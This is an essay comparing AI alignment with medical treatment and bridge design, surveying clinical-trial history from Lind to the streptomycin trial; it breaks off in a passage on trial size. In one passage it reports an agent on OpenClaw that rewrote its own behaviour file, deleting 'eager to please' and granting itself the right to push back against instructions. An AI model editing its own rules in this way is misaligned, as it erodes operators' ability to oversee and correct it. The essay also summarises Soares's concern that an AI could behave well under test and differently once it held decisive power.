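# Medicine as a Model for AI Alignment: Treatment, Trials and Drug Approval

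## What is being compared: trained models, bridges and patients

AI alignment is the work of making an AI model pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of that work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train a model, test what it does, and train it further, rather than writing the behaviour they want as rules in a program. Structural engineers, by contrast, calculate that a bridge will stand before construction starts. Doctors treat a body that nobody designed and that they understand only in part, and they often learn whether a treatment works by trying it.

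Is alignment more like bridge-building or medicine? Doctors treated patients for many centuries before they had a reliable way to tell which treatments worked, and the randomised trial, the method they now trust most, entered medicine only in the 1940s. If alignment is more like medicine, what does that slow progress imply for companies that release a new model every few months?

### How a language model gets its behaviour

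A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in text as numbers and predicts what comes next. The prediction depends on the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), so they start with random ones. They then give the network a snippet of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times.

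Developers call this stage pre-training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and many writing styles because all of these help in predicting text. A base model only continues text, so if someone types a question, it may answer it or may produce five more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training data.

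Wanted behaviour comes mostly from a second stage of training, called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of requests with good answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at thousands to millions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict such rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the original model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correct results directly. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between these techniques and tests until the results meet the specification. Any such deliberate change meant to improve behaviour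 counts as an alignment intervention, as does filtering the training data or editing the model's internal activity.

A developer can write a specification, such as that the model must never help anyone make a nerve agent, but nobody can derive from the weights whether the model will comply. Running the model on one prompt shows how it answers that prompt. To know how it would answer every prompt users might type, developers would need a calculation that covers them all without running the model on each one, and no such calculation exists for large language models. Developers therefore test a sample of prompts and hope that the rest are similar.

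Researchers with access to a model's weights can read every one of them and record the activity of every component while the model works. Quanta Magazine remarks that any neuroscientist would envy such data. But researchers still cannot tell from this data how the model will respond to a new prompt. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the situation to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed the plant without knowing how it works.

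Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, has made progress, but some of its findings are discouraging. Researchers have switched off one part of a model and watched other parts take over its function. They have also had strong evidence that a piece of knowledge was stored in one place, then changed it by editing a different place. Nate Soares complained in a 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, that the field had little idea what post-training does to a model's internals. That verdict is old by the standards of AI, and Wattenberg thought in 2025 that researchers were well ahead of where they had been five years earlier. Even so, while no bridge builder needs a team to work out what its own bridges are doing, every frontier lab has such a team for its AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026).

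### How engineers design a bridge

Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a chapter from the design manual of California's transport department, requires the strength, stiffness and stability of each component, and of the whole bridge, to exceed the largest demands that loads could place on them during the bridge's design life. Engineers know what those loads are: the weight of the structure, traffic, wind, and occasionally an earthquake or a ship hitting a pier. They also know from tests how much force steel and concrete can withstand. They connect the two with structural analysis, calculating how much force each load puts on each part.

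Then comes a margin. Under the older American method the engineer divides a part's strength by a safety factor and keeps the working load below the result. For structural steel the factor was 1.82 in tension and 2.12 in compression, so a steel bar that fails under a pull of 182 tonnes was allowed to carry 100. The current method puts a margin on both sides of an inequality:

Σ γQ ≤ φR

Here Q is the effect of each load and R is the calculated strength of the part. The load factors γ scale the loads up, and the resistance factor φ allows for a part that turns out weaker than calculated. The weight of the bridge's components gets a load factor of 1.25, and traffic gets 1.75 because it varies more. If the components' weight puts 100 units of force on a girder and traffic puts 60, the engineer has to design the girder for 230 units rather than 160.

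The people who write the code choose these factors with the help of a quantity called the reliability index. They treat load and strength as random quantities, each with a mean and a spread, and calculate

β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

where σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of strength and load. The index counts how many standard deviations lie between the average margin and failure. American bridge code aims at 3.5. If load and strength both follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that the load on a part exceeds its strength.

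The choice of 3.5 is less principled than the formula. Caltrans says the code's writers gathered about 200 representative bridges, calculated the index each had under the older rules, and chose 3.5 because it was typical of past practice. The older safety factors also rested mainly on experience and judgement, so bridge design is partly empirical too. But once the numbers are in the code, an engineer can use that experience to predict how a bridge not yet built will bear a load nobody has yet put on it. Alignment has no equivalent of R, a strength that developers could measure once and then rely on for prompts they never tried.

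### How doctors treat a patient

A doctor did not design the body she treats and cannot observe most of it directly, so each step of her routine makes up for something she cannot see. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which proposes applying clinical methods to AI models, describes this routine. The doctor looks for outward signs such as yellowed skin, asks what the patient feels, orders blood tests or a scan, compares the results with known diseases, treats the patient, and watches what happens.

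She may not know why the treatment works, either. Aspirin is an example. People chewed or brewed willow bark, which contains a related substance, for more than 2,000 years, and aspirin itself went on sale in 1899. For the next three quarters of a century, according to Smith, Elwood and colleagues (2014) in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, doctors used it only against pain and fever. The pharmacologist John Vane did not explain the mechanism until the 1970s. Aspirin suppresses the body's production of substances called prostaglandins, as *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* summarises it. Aspirin also makes platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, less likely to clump together. Heart attacks are usually caused by a clot in an artery of the heart, so the drug might plausibly prevent some.

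Laurence Craven, an American general practitioner, had acted on that idea long before anyone could explain it. He had noticed that aspirin made dental patients bleed, and in 1950 he advised some 8,000 friends and patients to take it daily. In 1956 he reported that none of those who kept taking it had suffered a coronary or cerebral thrombosis. His result could not show whether aspirin had prevented any, because nobody knew how many thromboses 8,000 similar people would have had without it.

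### The vocabulary of a trial

The experiment that did settle it, at least for the first weeks after a heart attack, was ISIS-2. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, enrolled 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack in 417 hospitals. Its design shows what the basic terms mean:

- The **treatment** is whatever the researchers deliberately give. Here it was 160 mg of aspirin a day for a month. (The trial also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots.)
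- The **comparison group** consists of people who do not get the treatment, and its results show roughly what would have happened without it. In ISIS-2 these patients took a placebo, a dummy tablet. In other trials they get the usual care.
- **Randomisation** means that chance decides who goes into which group, and neither doctor nor patient has a say. An experiment that works this way is a randomised controlled trial.
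- The **endpoint** is the outcome that the study measures. In ISIS-2 it was death from a heart or blood-vessel cause within five weeks.

Of the patients on aspirin, 9.4% died this way, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo. That benefit is large by medical standards, though odd by engineering standards. *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* reports it as 42 patients treated for each death prevented. On a simple reading, about 88 of every 100 patients on aspirin would have survived the five weeks without it, nine died despite taking it, and two or three, whom no doctor can identify, survived because of it.

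The answer also depends on the kind of patient. *Aspirin for primary prevention of stroke in individuals without cardiovascular disease* pools eleven trials in people without heart disease and finds that 4.23% died with aspirin and 4.25% without it. Doctors no longer routinely recommend the drug to such people, though they still prescribe it after a first heart attack. Aspirin had been on sale for 126 years when Cleland and Clark (2025) argued, in *Aspirin for Secondary Prevention*, that there is no good evidence for continuing it beyond the first 4 to 12 weeks after a heart attack.

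Randomisation matters because of **confounding**, a difference between the compared groups, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. COVID-19 causes dangerous clots, so many doctors hoped that aspirin would help. Osborne, Veigulis and colleagues (2021), in *Association of mortality and aspirin prescription for COVID-19 patients*, found that 4.3% of US veterans with an aspirin prescription died within 30 days, against 10.5% of similar veterans without one. Chow, Rahnavard and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Early Aspirin Use With In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 112,269 hospital patients and found a smaller gap, 10.2% against 11.8%. But Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirin in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, randomly assigned 14,892 patients to receive aspirin or not, and 17% died in each group. Their estimate is compatible with anything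 from 11% fewer deaths to 4% more. For every 1,000 patients treated, aspirin prevented about six clots and caused about six major bleeds.

In the two studies of records, doctors chose which patients got aspirin, and they did not choose at random. In the study by Chow and colleagues, 55% of the patients on aspirin had heart disease, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only correct for what hospitals had recorded. Body mass index, for instance, was missing for 61% of the patients, so they left it out. They estimated that a hidden factor with only a modest link to both aspirin use and death (a risk ratio of 1.4 with each) could account for the whole benefit.

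The veterans were already taking aspirin when they caught the virus, whereas Abani and colleagues excluded anyone already on it, and their patients had fewer chronic illnesses than the veterans. Aspirin's effect may therefore have differed somewhat between the two groups. But deaths fell by more than half in the veterans' records and hardly at all in the randomised trial, and confounding more likely explains most of a gap that large.

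Experiences like this one are the reason for the **evidence hierarchy**, a ranking of study designs by how well they guard against error. The usual order, from weakest to strongest, is expert opinion and reasoning from mechanisms, reports of treated patients with no comparison group (such as Craven's), comparisons drawn from records, randomised trials, and systematic reviews that pool many such trials. A particular study can be better or worse than its design's rank, and a review is only as sound as the studies it pools. *All-cause and in-hospital mortality after aspirin use in patients hospitalized with COVID-19* pools the RECOVERY trial with a series of studies drawn from records, including the one with 112,269 patients, so any confounding in those studies affects the pooled result.

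## The argument that alignment resembles treatment more than bridge design

The case for medicine as a model rests on four claims about AI models:

1. Nobody designed a trained model part by part.
2. Researchers can see only some of what goes on inside it.
3. A change meant to fix one behaviour tends to disturb others.
4. Developers find out whether a change worked by looking at the results, because no theory lets them derive the results beforehand.

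Doctors are in much the same position with a patient, which is mostly not true of bridge engineers. On this argument, developers should therefore borrow methods from medicine rather than structural engineering.

### Who proposes it

In *Medicine for Artificial Intelligence (MAI)*, Kato, Komura and colleagues (2025) proposed treating AI failures as diseases and included a catalogue of disorders. Jeong, who has a medical degree and works in an electrical engineering and computer science department, published a broader version in March 2026. He divides "Model Medicine" into fifteen subdisciplines and describes its relation to human medicine as a "structural isomorphism", not merely an analogy.

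Jeong uses "isomorphism" more loosely than mathematicians do, for whom it is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves every relation inside them. Jeong's comparison is that doctors and AI researchers both have to assess and correct a complex system whose inner states they can only partly observe. But this is also true of engineers who maintain an ageing bridge, since they can't see the rust inside a cable, so the comparison is too general to settle which field AI researchers should borrow from.

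Jeong's practical argument is better. Researchers who built their own framework would have to re-solve problems that medicine has worked on for centuries, such as how to tell a symptom from the condition behind it or how to judge whether a treatment helped. He also points out that people who study models' internals, write benchmarks, look for harmful outputs or monitor deployed systems often don't realize they are working on the same problem. In his scheme, interpretability is anatomy and physiology, benchmarks are diagnostic tests, and alignment is a branch of therapy.

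He has built a tool that displays a model's internals much as brain scans display a brain, and he has run experiments on how a model's weights and surroundings together produce behaviour. But he acknowledges that he has not validated his index of model temperament beyond a few first cases, that his system for describing symptoms has had little testing, and that three of the five layers in his diagnostic scheme are still only concepts. He also calls the therapeutic part "entirely theoretical", which is a large gap in a proposal to treat models as doctors treat patients.

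### Not designed part by part

The first premise is true of the weights. It is less true of the model as a whole, because developers choose the network's layout, the training data and the behaviour they reward, and nobody made such choices for the human body. Bridge engineers also rely on things nobody designed, such as the riverbed under a pier. They test the ground and the materials, and they can count on the results once the bridge is standing. The argument should therefore depend on whether a tested part will behave the same way in new surroundings, regardless of who or what made it.

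The same instructions can affect language models differently, just as the same drug can help one patient and do nothing for another. Jeong recorded 24,923 decisions by 720 AI agents, running on four different models, as they traded, negotiated and managed resources in a simulated economy. Of the agents running on a model called Mistral, 95% survived when their instructions gave them the role of a citizen, but 15% survived in the role of a merchant. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, did about equally well in every role.

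The evidence is modest, though. Jeong's formal test of whether the effect of surroundings depends on the model compared languages rather than roles. Its p-value was 0.039, so a result at least this strong would turn up about once in 25 tries if no such dependence existed. The agents also ran on fairly small models and were playing a game, so developers may learn little from the results about how a large model handles ordinary work.

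### Only partly visible

Jeong compares the doctor, who cannot see a patient's liver, with the AI engineer, who cannot see why a model makes something up. The comparison is inexact, because doctors lack data about the inside of the body, whereas AI researchers have data about the inside of the model but cannot interpret most of it.

Jeong's historical comparison allows for this. Andreas Vesalius published the first scientific anatomy of the human body in 1543, but knowing where the liver was didn't enable a doctor to tell hepatitis from cirrhosis. Rudolf Virchow didn't trace disease to cells until 1858, and William Osler turned such knowledge into a systematic practice of diagnosis and treatment later in the century. Jeong places interpretability somewhere between Vesalius and Virchow. The order of the stages is plausible, but the dates can't be used to predict how long the next stage will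 take, because researchers can copy a model and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like.

Bridge engineers cannot see the forces inside a girder either, but they calculate them. Poor visibility is a serious problem only for people who have no theory for working out what they can't see, so the second premise largely reduces to the fourth.

Changes that matter can occur outside the model. Jeong describes an AI agent on a platform called OpenClaw that kept its rules of behaviour in a text file. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other twelve, deleting the words "eager to please" and giving itself the right to push back against instructions. The weights never changed, so no scan of them could have revealed this. Jeong takes the case as a reason for clinical methods. But an ordinary software engineering tool, the git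 diff command, was enough to detect the changes by listing the differences between versions of the file, though it could not settle whether they were a problem.

### Side effects

Jeong ranks alignment interventions by how much of the model they alter. Changing the instructions is non-invasive. Editing selected weights to correct one behaviour is like a targeted drug, and fine-tuning the whole model is like chemotherapy, which works but affects the entire system. Changing the network's layout is like surgery.

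Changes to a bridge's design have side effects too. A thicker deck is stronger but heavier, and every girder and pier below has to carry the extra weight. The engineer adds that weight to the load and rechecks each part before anyone pours concrete. A doctor can't calculate a drug's side effects this way. Researchers learned how often aspirin causes major bleeds in COVID-19 patients by giving it to thousands of them and counting the bleeds.

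Like doctors, developers have to check for side effects. After fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, they have to test whether it now refuses harmless ones as well. Jeong's ranking is a sensible guess about which interventions need the most checking afterwards, but it doesn't include the experiments needed to measure how large the side effects are.

### A skill that can fail when practised well

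The contrast between builders and doctors is nearly two thousand years old. Di Piazza (2016), in *The Uncertainty of Medicine*, discusses an ancient handbook traditionally attributed to Galen, the most famous doctor of the Roman Empire. Its author distinguishes the skills of carpenters, shipbuilders and architects, who always reach their goal, from those of doctors, orators, ship captains and archers, who usually but not always do. The Greek name for the second kind of skill was *technē stochastikē*, from a word for aiming at a target.

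According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, held that a carpenter who fails must have made a mistake, but a doctor can do everything right and the patient can still die, because chance can intervene. The cure is not wholly in the doctor's power, so her task is to try everything possible.

Di Piazza suggests that, for the handbook's author, builders had an advantage over doctors because they worked with numbers and measures. Galen complained that a doctor often knows which purgative a patient needs but not how much to give. Doctors now measure doses to the milligram and still can't promise a cure, so measurement no longer explains the difference. Bridge engineers also accept a small chance of failure, but they can estimate it before they build. Nobody could have calculated the death rates in ISIS-2,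 the large aspirin trial, before the patients took their tablets. Developers can't calculate how often a new model will misbehave either, so the fourth premise holds up well.

If alignment is a skill like medical treatment, a developer could follow the best available practice, release a model that does serious harm, and truthfully say that nobody made a mistake. That would give companies a convenient defence. Doctors can use this defence because their profession has standards of care, many of them based on trials, that others can use to check what a doctor did. Developers need similar standards before they can use it too.

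Aristotle's account of medicine also assumed that exceptions are rare. In his account, a doctor knows that a remedy works unless something unusual intervenes, but not when that will happen. Chatbot users, however, can deliberately look for unusual cases.

### What medicine is for, and what doctors are good at

Philosophers still argue about what kind of activity medicine is. Munson (1981), in *Why medicine cannot be a science*, holds that medicine is scientific but can never become a science, because it aims at health rather than knowledge and has different criteria of success. By medicine's criteria, aspirin was a success for some 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked. Munson thinks medicine would remain a separate enterprise even if biology one day accounted for everything doctors know.

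Varga (2024), in *Inquiry in Medical Science*, replies that science aims at understanding, and that people want understanding largely so they can act on the world, which would remove the supposed difference in aims. Lalumera (2026), in *Review of Somogy Varga’s Science, Medicine, and the Aims of Inquiry*, admires the book but doubts that medicine has a single aim for philosophers to discover, because medicine has no founding document and the values that guide an emergency room differ from those that guide a laboratory.

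This dispute matters less for alignment than one might expect. By Munson's test, neither alignment nor bridge building is a science, because alignment researchers want models that behave as intended and bridge builders want a bridge that stands. Munson separates medicine from physics and biology, but he gives no reason to think that alignment is closer to medicine than to engineering.

Alex Broadbent's account is more useful. As Fuller (2021) describes it in *Demarcating and Judging Medicine*, Broadbent asks why medicine persisted when doctors cured few people for most of history. He concludes that medicine aims to cure, but that doctors' competence is in understanding and predicting disease. Fuller objects that their explanations were mostly false too. Doctors relied on Hippocrates as their authority for almost 2,000 years and made little progress in that time. Fuller would rather define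 medicine by what doctors try to do, which includes treating people, whether or not they do it well.

AI developers are almost the reverse of Broadbent's doctor. They can use post-training to turn a base model into a useful assistant reliably enough to sell, but nobody can fully explain how the resulting model works. On Broadbent's view, then, alignment has treatments but lacks much of the competence that makes someone a doctor, which is a reason to value interpretability even before it leads to any treatments. On Fuller's view, alignment already does what medicine does, though it may do it well or badly.

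### Engineers also build without a full theory

An engineer might object that bridge design is an unusually mature branch of engineering to compare with alignment. Even there, the reliability target in the American bridge code came from past practice, and younger branches have had less theory to go on. A reader commenting on Nate Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the example of the Wright brothers, who began with the published aerodynamics of their day, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data. According to the comment, they solved the problem of steering once their glider flew well enough for them to work on it.

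This objection seems right to me neither as a refutation nor as a quibble.

It changes what follows from the fourth premise without refuting it. Alignment may need outcome tests because the field is young, in which case a better theory could one day replace many of them, as calculation has replaced much trial and error in aircraft design. Or it may need them because trained models are like bodies, in which case the tests may remain necessary even with a better theory. Researchers have learned a great deal of biology and chemistry since 1900, but regulators still require trials of drugs whose mechanism is well understood.

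The four premises also do not single out medicine, since they fit farming about as well. Agricultural researchers were randomising field plots in the 1920s, two decades before doctors randomised patients. The better reason to look to medicine is its long experience with companies that test the products they hope to sell, where mistakes can kill patients.

### Soares and the first real attempt

Soares agrees with much of the description but rejects the remedy. He too thinks that trained minds are grown, and he expects their workings to be a mess of coincidences and hacks. But he thinks the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people are quite dim without a "science of artificial minds". To meet his standard for such a science, researchers would have to write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained models do, and identify strange failures in advance rather than by trial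 and error.

One of Soares's reasons is that test results may not carry over to the case that matters most. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. Once he commands the army, he has different options, so his good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he will do. Soares thinks the same is true of an AI that could gain decisive power over everyone else. Doctors learn from failures. In ISIS-2, hundreds of patients died in each group, and doctors used the difference to treat later patients better. After the failure Soares has in mind, there might be no later chance to use what was learned.

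If Soares is right about the danger, outcome tests on weaker models are not enough. But he says a theory might not be enough either. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for a long time, yet a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light would go off course if engineers relied on it. Soares also expects that researchers who understand models better will learn to make them more powerful before they learn to align them. And he doubts that regulators could tell a real solution from a false one while the science is so immature. He therefore recommends stopping and looking for another route, rather than doing alignment the way engineers design bridges.

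His argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will pursue outcomes of their own and that the first serious failure will be final. If smaller failures come first and resemble the large one, developers can learn from them as doctors do. With the models now on sale, developers can usually find a fault, retrain the model and release it again.

Research on much stronger future systems is like trying to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet, when nobody can examine a patient or try a drug. Scientists normally test predictions, and engineers try something and repair what fails. Neither method works directly on a system that doesn't exist, so some alignment researchers reason more like theoretical computer scientists, who often show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version is hard.

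One worry is that people's values change, which leaves an AI without a fixed target. Alignment would be difficult even if those values stayed the same, because a developer has to reward some measurable proxy for what people value, and strong optimisation tends to make the two diverge. If a moving target is harder to hit than a fixed one, this difficulty applies to changing values too. A similar argument shows only that competence alone does not guarantee good behaviour. A very capable AI would presumably understand what people want, but it could understand this without acting on it.

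Such reasoning would rank near the bottom of medicine's evidence hierarchy, alongside arguments from mechanism. Doctors sometimes prepare for diseases that have not arrived, for instance by developing vaccines against bird flu strains that do not yet spread between people. They work with the closest available relatives of the virus they fear. AI researchers do much the same when they test today's models to learn about later ones, and they won't know how similar the models are until the later ones exist.

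## From bedside experience to the randomised trial

For most of medicine's history, doctors relied on arguments from mechanism and on their own experience, which led them to bleed patients for more than 2,000 years. *Once upon a time, inflammation* reports that Hippocrates, Galen, Avicenna and the physicians of the French kings all recommended bloodletting. Ambroise Paré, a sixteenth-century surgeon, bled one young man 27 times in four days and described the case so that younger surgeons would be less timid. Guy Patin, a dean of the Paris medical school in the seventeenth century, thought no other remedy worked so many miracles. He bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times.

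Patin was presumably sincere, since he used the treatment on his family and himself. He had probably seen many patients recover after bleeding, and he wrongly concluded that the bleeding had cured them.

### Why experience misled doctors

Many illnesses end by themselves. A doctor who bleeds every patient with a fever will see most of them recover, but he won't learn how they would have done without the bleeding. Even some deadly diseases can end without treatment. Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, recalls that before there were drugs for tuberculosis of the lungs, patients often recovered from it, even when it was very advanced. The poet Petrarch wrote in 1364 that he had heard a famous physician imagine a thousand similar men with the same disease, half of whom followed their doctors' prescriptions while the other half took nothing. The physician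 was sure the untreated half would do better, but nobody ran the experiment.

People also tend to see a doctor when they feel worst. Suppose a man's back pain averages 5 on a scale of 10 but varies between 2 and 8, and he goes to the doctor on a day when it reaches 8. Whatever the doctor does, the pain will probably be closer to 5 a week later. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It occurs with anything that fluctuates, and it makes useless treatments look effective.

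Memory makes bedside experience even less reliable. A doctor would remember the patient who got out of bed the morning after being bled. If a patient died instead, the doctor could suppose that the bleeding had come too late or removed too little blood.

Doctors also choose whom to treat, which leads to confounding. A surgeon who operates only on the strongest patients will see them outlive the rest even if the operation is worthless. The same problem made aspirin look useful against COVID-19 in hospital records.

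### Louis counts his patients

In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis tried to replace impressions with counts. He reported on 78 patients with pneumonia, 28 of whom died. According to *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a review from the time, he had bled all of them, usually taking 10 to 15 ounces per bleeding.

*An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, another review of Louis's work, reports that patients he bled early died more often than those he bled later, the opposite of what we would expect if bleeding helped. Of the 41 patients first bled within the first four days of illness, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). Louis called the result frightful. He also looked at how long the illness lasted, checked whether age, severity or other remedies could explain the results, and concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the course of pneumonia.

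Louis's figures do not prove that early bleeding killed anyone. A patient who died on the third day could not be in the late group, so everyone in that group had survived the most dangerous days. The groups were also small, and if timing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. Because Louis had bled everyone, he also could not compare bleeding with leaving patients alone.

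Still, he had given doctors a reason to doubt a treatment that most of them took for granted. They kept bleeding patients long afterwards, which *The Decline and Fall of Materia Medica and the Rise of Pharmacology* attributes partly to the continuing authority of ancient writers.

### Lind's sailors

James Lind, a British naval surgeon, had compared treatments side by side almost a century earlier. In 1747, on HMS *Salisbury*, he divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs. According to *An inflection point in global public health*, the pairs received cider, weak sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spicy paste, or two oranges and a lemon. The two men who ate the fruit recovered within a week and then helped nurse the others.

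Lind made sure that his patients all had the same symptoms, slept in the same part of the ship and ate the same food. Modern writers sometimes call this the first randomised trial, but as Chalmers (2010) points out in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, Lind never explained how he decided which men got the fruit. This matters because only two men got each treatment. Suppose that two of the twelve were about to recover anyway. The chance that both of them got the fruit was 1 in 66 if Lind drew lots, but nobody can calculate it if he chose the men himself.

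Lind published his results in 1753, but the Admiralty did not order citrus rations until 1795, 48 years after the experiment. *History Repeating* attributes the delay to rival theories of the disease, unreliable citrus extracts, the difficulty of supplying ships and institutional resistance. The supply problem could probably have been overcome. Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, complained in the 1780s that the navy was relying on malt essence and sauerkraut when it could have been issuing lemon or lime juice. He mentioned a Dutch ship, captured in 1782, that carried more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice, which he thought would have kept for several years.

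The extracts were a more serious problem. Boiling the juice or letting it touch copper made it useless, and limes worked less well than lemons. Vitamin C was unknown, so nobody could explain why. A doctor who tried a boiled extract and saw no improvement had some reason to think that Lind was wrong. According to *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, doctors were still disputing the remedy more than a century after the navy adopted it.

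### Semmelweis's two clinics

Ignaz Semmelweis worked at the maternity hospital in Vienna, which had two clinics. Medical students attended births in the first and midwives in the second, and about three times as many women died in the first, according to *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*. Most of these deaths were from childbed fever, an infection after birth. Semmelweis copied the second clinic's delivery position, but it made no difference. Then, in early 1847, his friend Jakob Kolletschka cut a finger during a post-mortem and died of an infection within days. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected to women in labour. In May he had them start washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

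*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reanalyses the hospital's records:

| Period | Where | Deaths from childbed fever |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | First clinic | 11.3% (2,117 of 18,793) |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | First clinic | 4.9% (75 of 1,523) |
| 1848, with handwashing | Both clinics | 1.3% |

The middle row shows why comparing only before and after can mislead. Deaths had fallen by more than half before handwashing began. If Semmelweis had introduced a useless remedy in November 1846, he would have seen the same fall and might well have credited the remedy.

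But the second clinic gave him a comparison group from the same city and the same years. The older records also fit his explanation. The rate was typically 0.8% between 1784 and 1822, and it rose only after the hospital introduced pathological anatomy in 1823, reaching 12.1% in 1842. Together, this evidence makes a strong case, though not as strong as a randomised trial would.

Most European professors still rejected his theory because it conflicted with their beliefs about the causes of disease. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* notes that many of them adopted the handwashing anyway. British doctors were already doing it because they had earlier accepted that the disease was contagious. In Vienna, Semmelweis's successors opposed his theory, and the death rate in the first clinic rose again to 9.1% in 1854, although the washing rule officially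 remained in force. Semmelweis suspected them of letting students ignore the rule. Antiseptic methods spread widely only after the surgeon Joseph Lister published his own in 1867, two decades after the handwashing began.

### From taking turns to drawing lots

By then some doctors were forming comparison groups by alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour tested whether belladonna, a plant drug, prevented scarlet fever. He split 151 boys into two groups by taking them alternately from a list, so that nobody could accuse him of choosing who went into which. Alternation was fairer than letting a doctor pick, and it remained the usual method for almost a century.

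The weakness of alternation is that everyone knows what the next patient will get. Matthews (2026), in a history of randomised trials, describes a trial of a pneumonia serum that Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) ran in the early 1930s. The doctors were supposed to alternate, but some put older patients into the comparison group so as not to waste serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the trial in 1933, and his report was so damning that the council's secretary kept it even from the doctors who had taken part.

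### The streptomycin trial, step by step

Hill got the chance to do better after the Second World War. American researchers had discovered streptomycin, an antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria in test tubes and in guinea pigs. Britain was short of dollars and could not buy enough for every patient, so Hill argued that it would be unethical not to use its small supply to find out how well the drug worked. Crofton, who ran the trial at one of the hospitals, describes the procedure.

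The organisers admitted only people aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly advancing tuberculosis in both lungs, confirmed by finding the bacteria. Patients also had to be unsuitable for the surgical treatment of the time, which collapsed the lung. These restrictions kept differences between patients from obscuring the drug's effect.

**A comparison group.** One group received streptomycin and bed rest, and the other bed rest alone, the standard treatment. Because some patients recover without drugs, the organisers needed to know how many. (Scottish doctors later tested bed rest in a randomised trial of its own and found no evidence that it helped.)

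Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate allocation sequence for men and for women at each hospital. On average, random allocation spreads both known and unknown differences between patients evenly across the groups.

**Concealment.** Each sealed envelope held a card marked S or C and showed only a number and the hospital's name on the outside. The organisers opened the next envelope only after accepting a patient. Random numbers alone would not have prevented bias, because a doctor who can see a random list can exploit it as easily as alternation. If he knows that the next place is for bed rest, he may hold back a patient he especially wants to save. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* adds that he may describe the trial to patients differently depending on which treatment is next.

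The three specialists who graded the monthly chest X-rays and the bacteriologists who examined sputum did not know which treatment each patient had received. This blinding mattered because judging whether a shadow on a lung has shrunk takes some interpretation, and a specialist who hopes that the drug works may see improvement that isn't there.

**An endpoint that needs no interpretation.** The organisers also counted deaths.

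The blinding was incomplete, because the comparison group received no dummy injections and the ward staff knew who was getting the drug. They could have looked after those patients better, though Crofton says both groups otherwise received the same care. Nobody told the patients they were in a trial, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow today.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton counts 15 deaths on bed rest, but Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, reports a ratio of 3.70 between the two death rates, which fits 14. Armitage calculates that a difference this large would occur less than once in 100 such trials if the drug had no effect.

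Over the next six months, almost equal numbers of patients died in the two groups, eight and nine by Crofton's count, as bacteria in the treated patients became resistant to the drug. If the organisers had stopped counting deaths after the first six months, they would have thought streptomycin was closer to a cure than it was.

### How many patients a trial needs

A well-designed trial can still be too small to show anything. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered a rule simple enough to memorise:

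n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, p is the average of the two event rates, and d is the difference between them that researchers want to detect.

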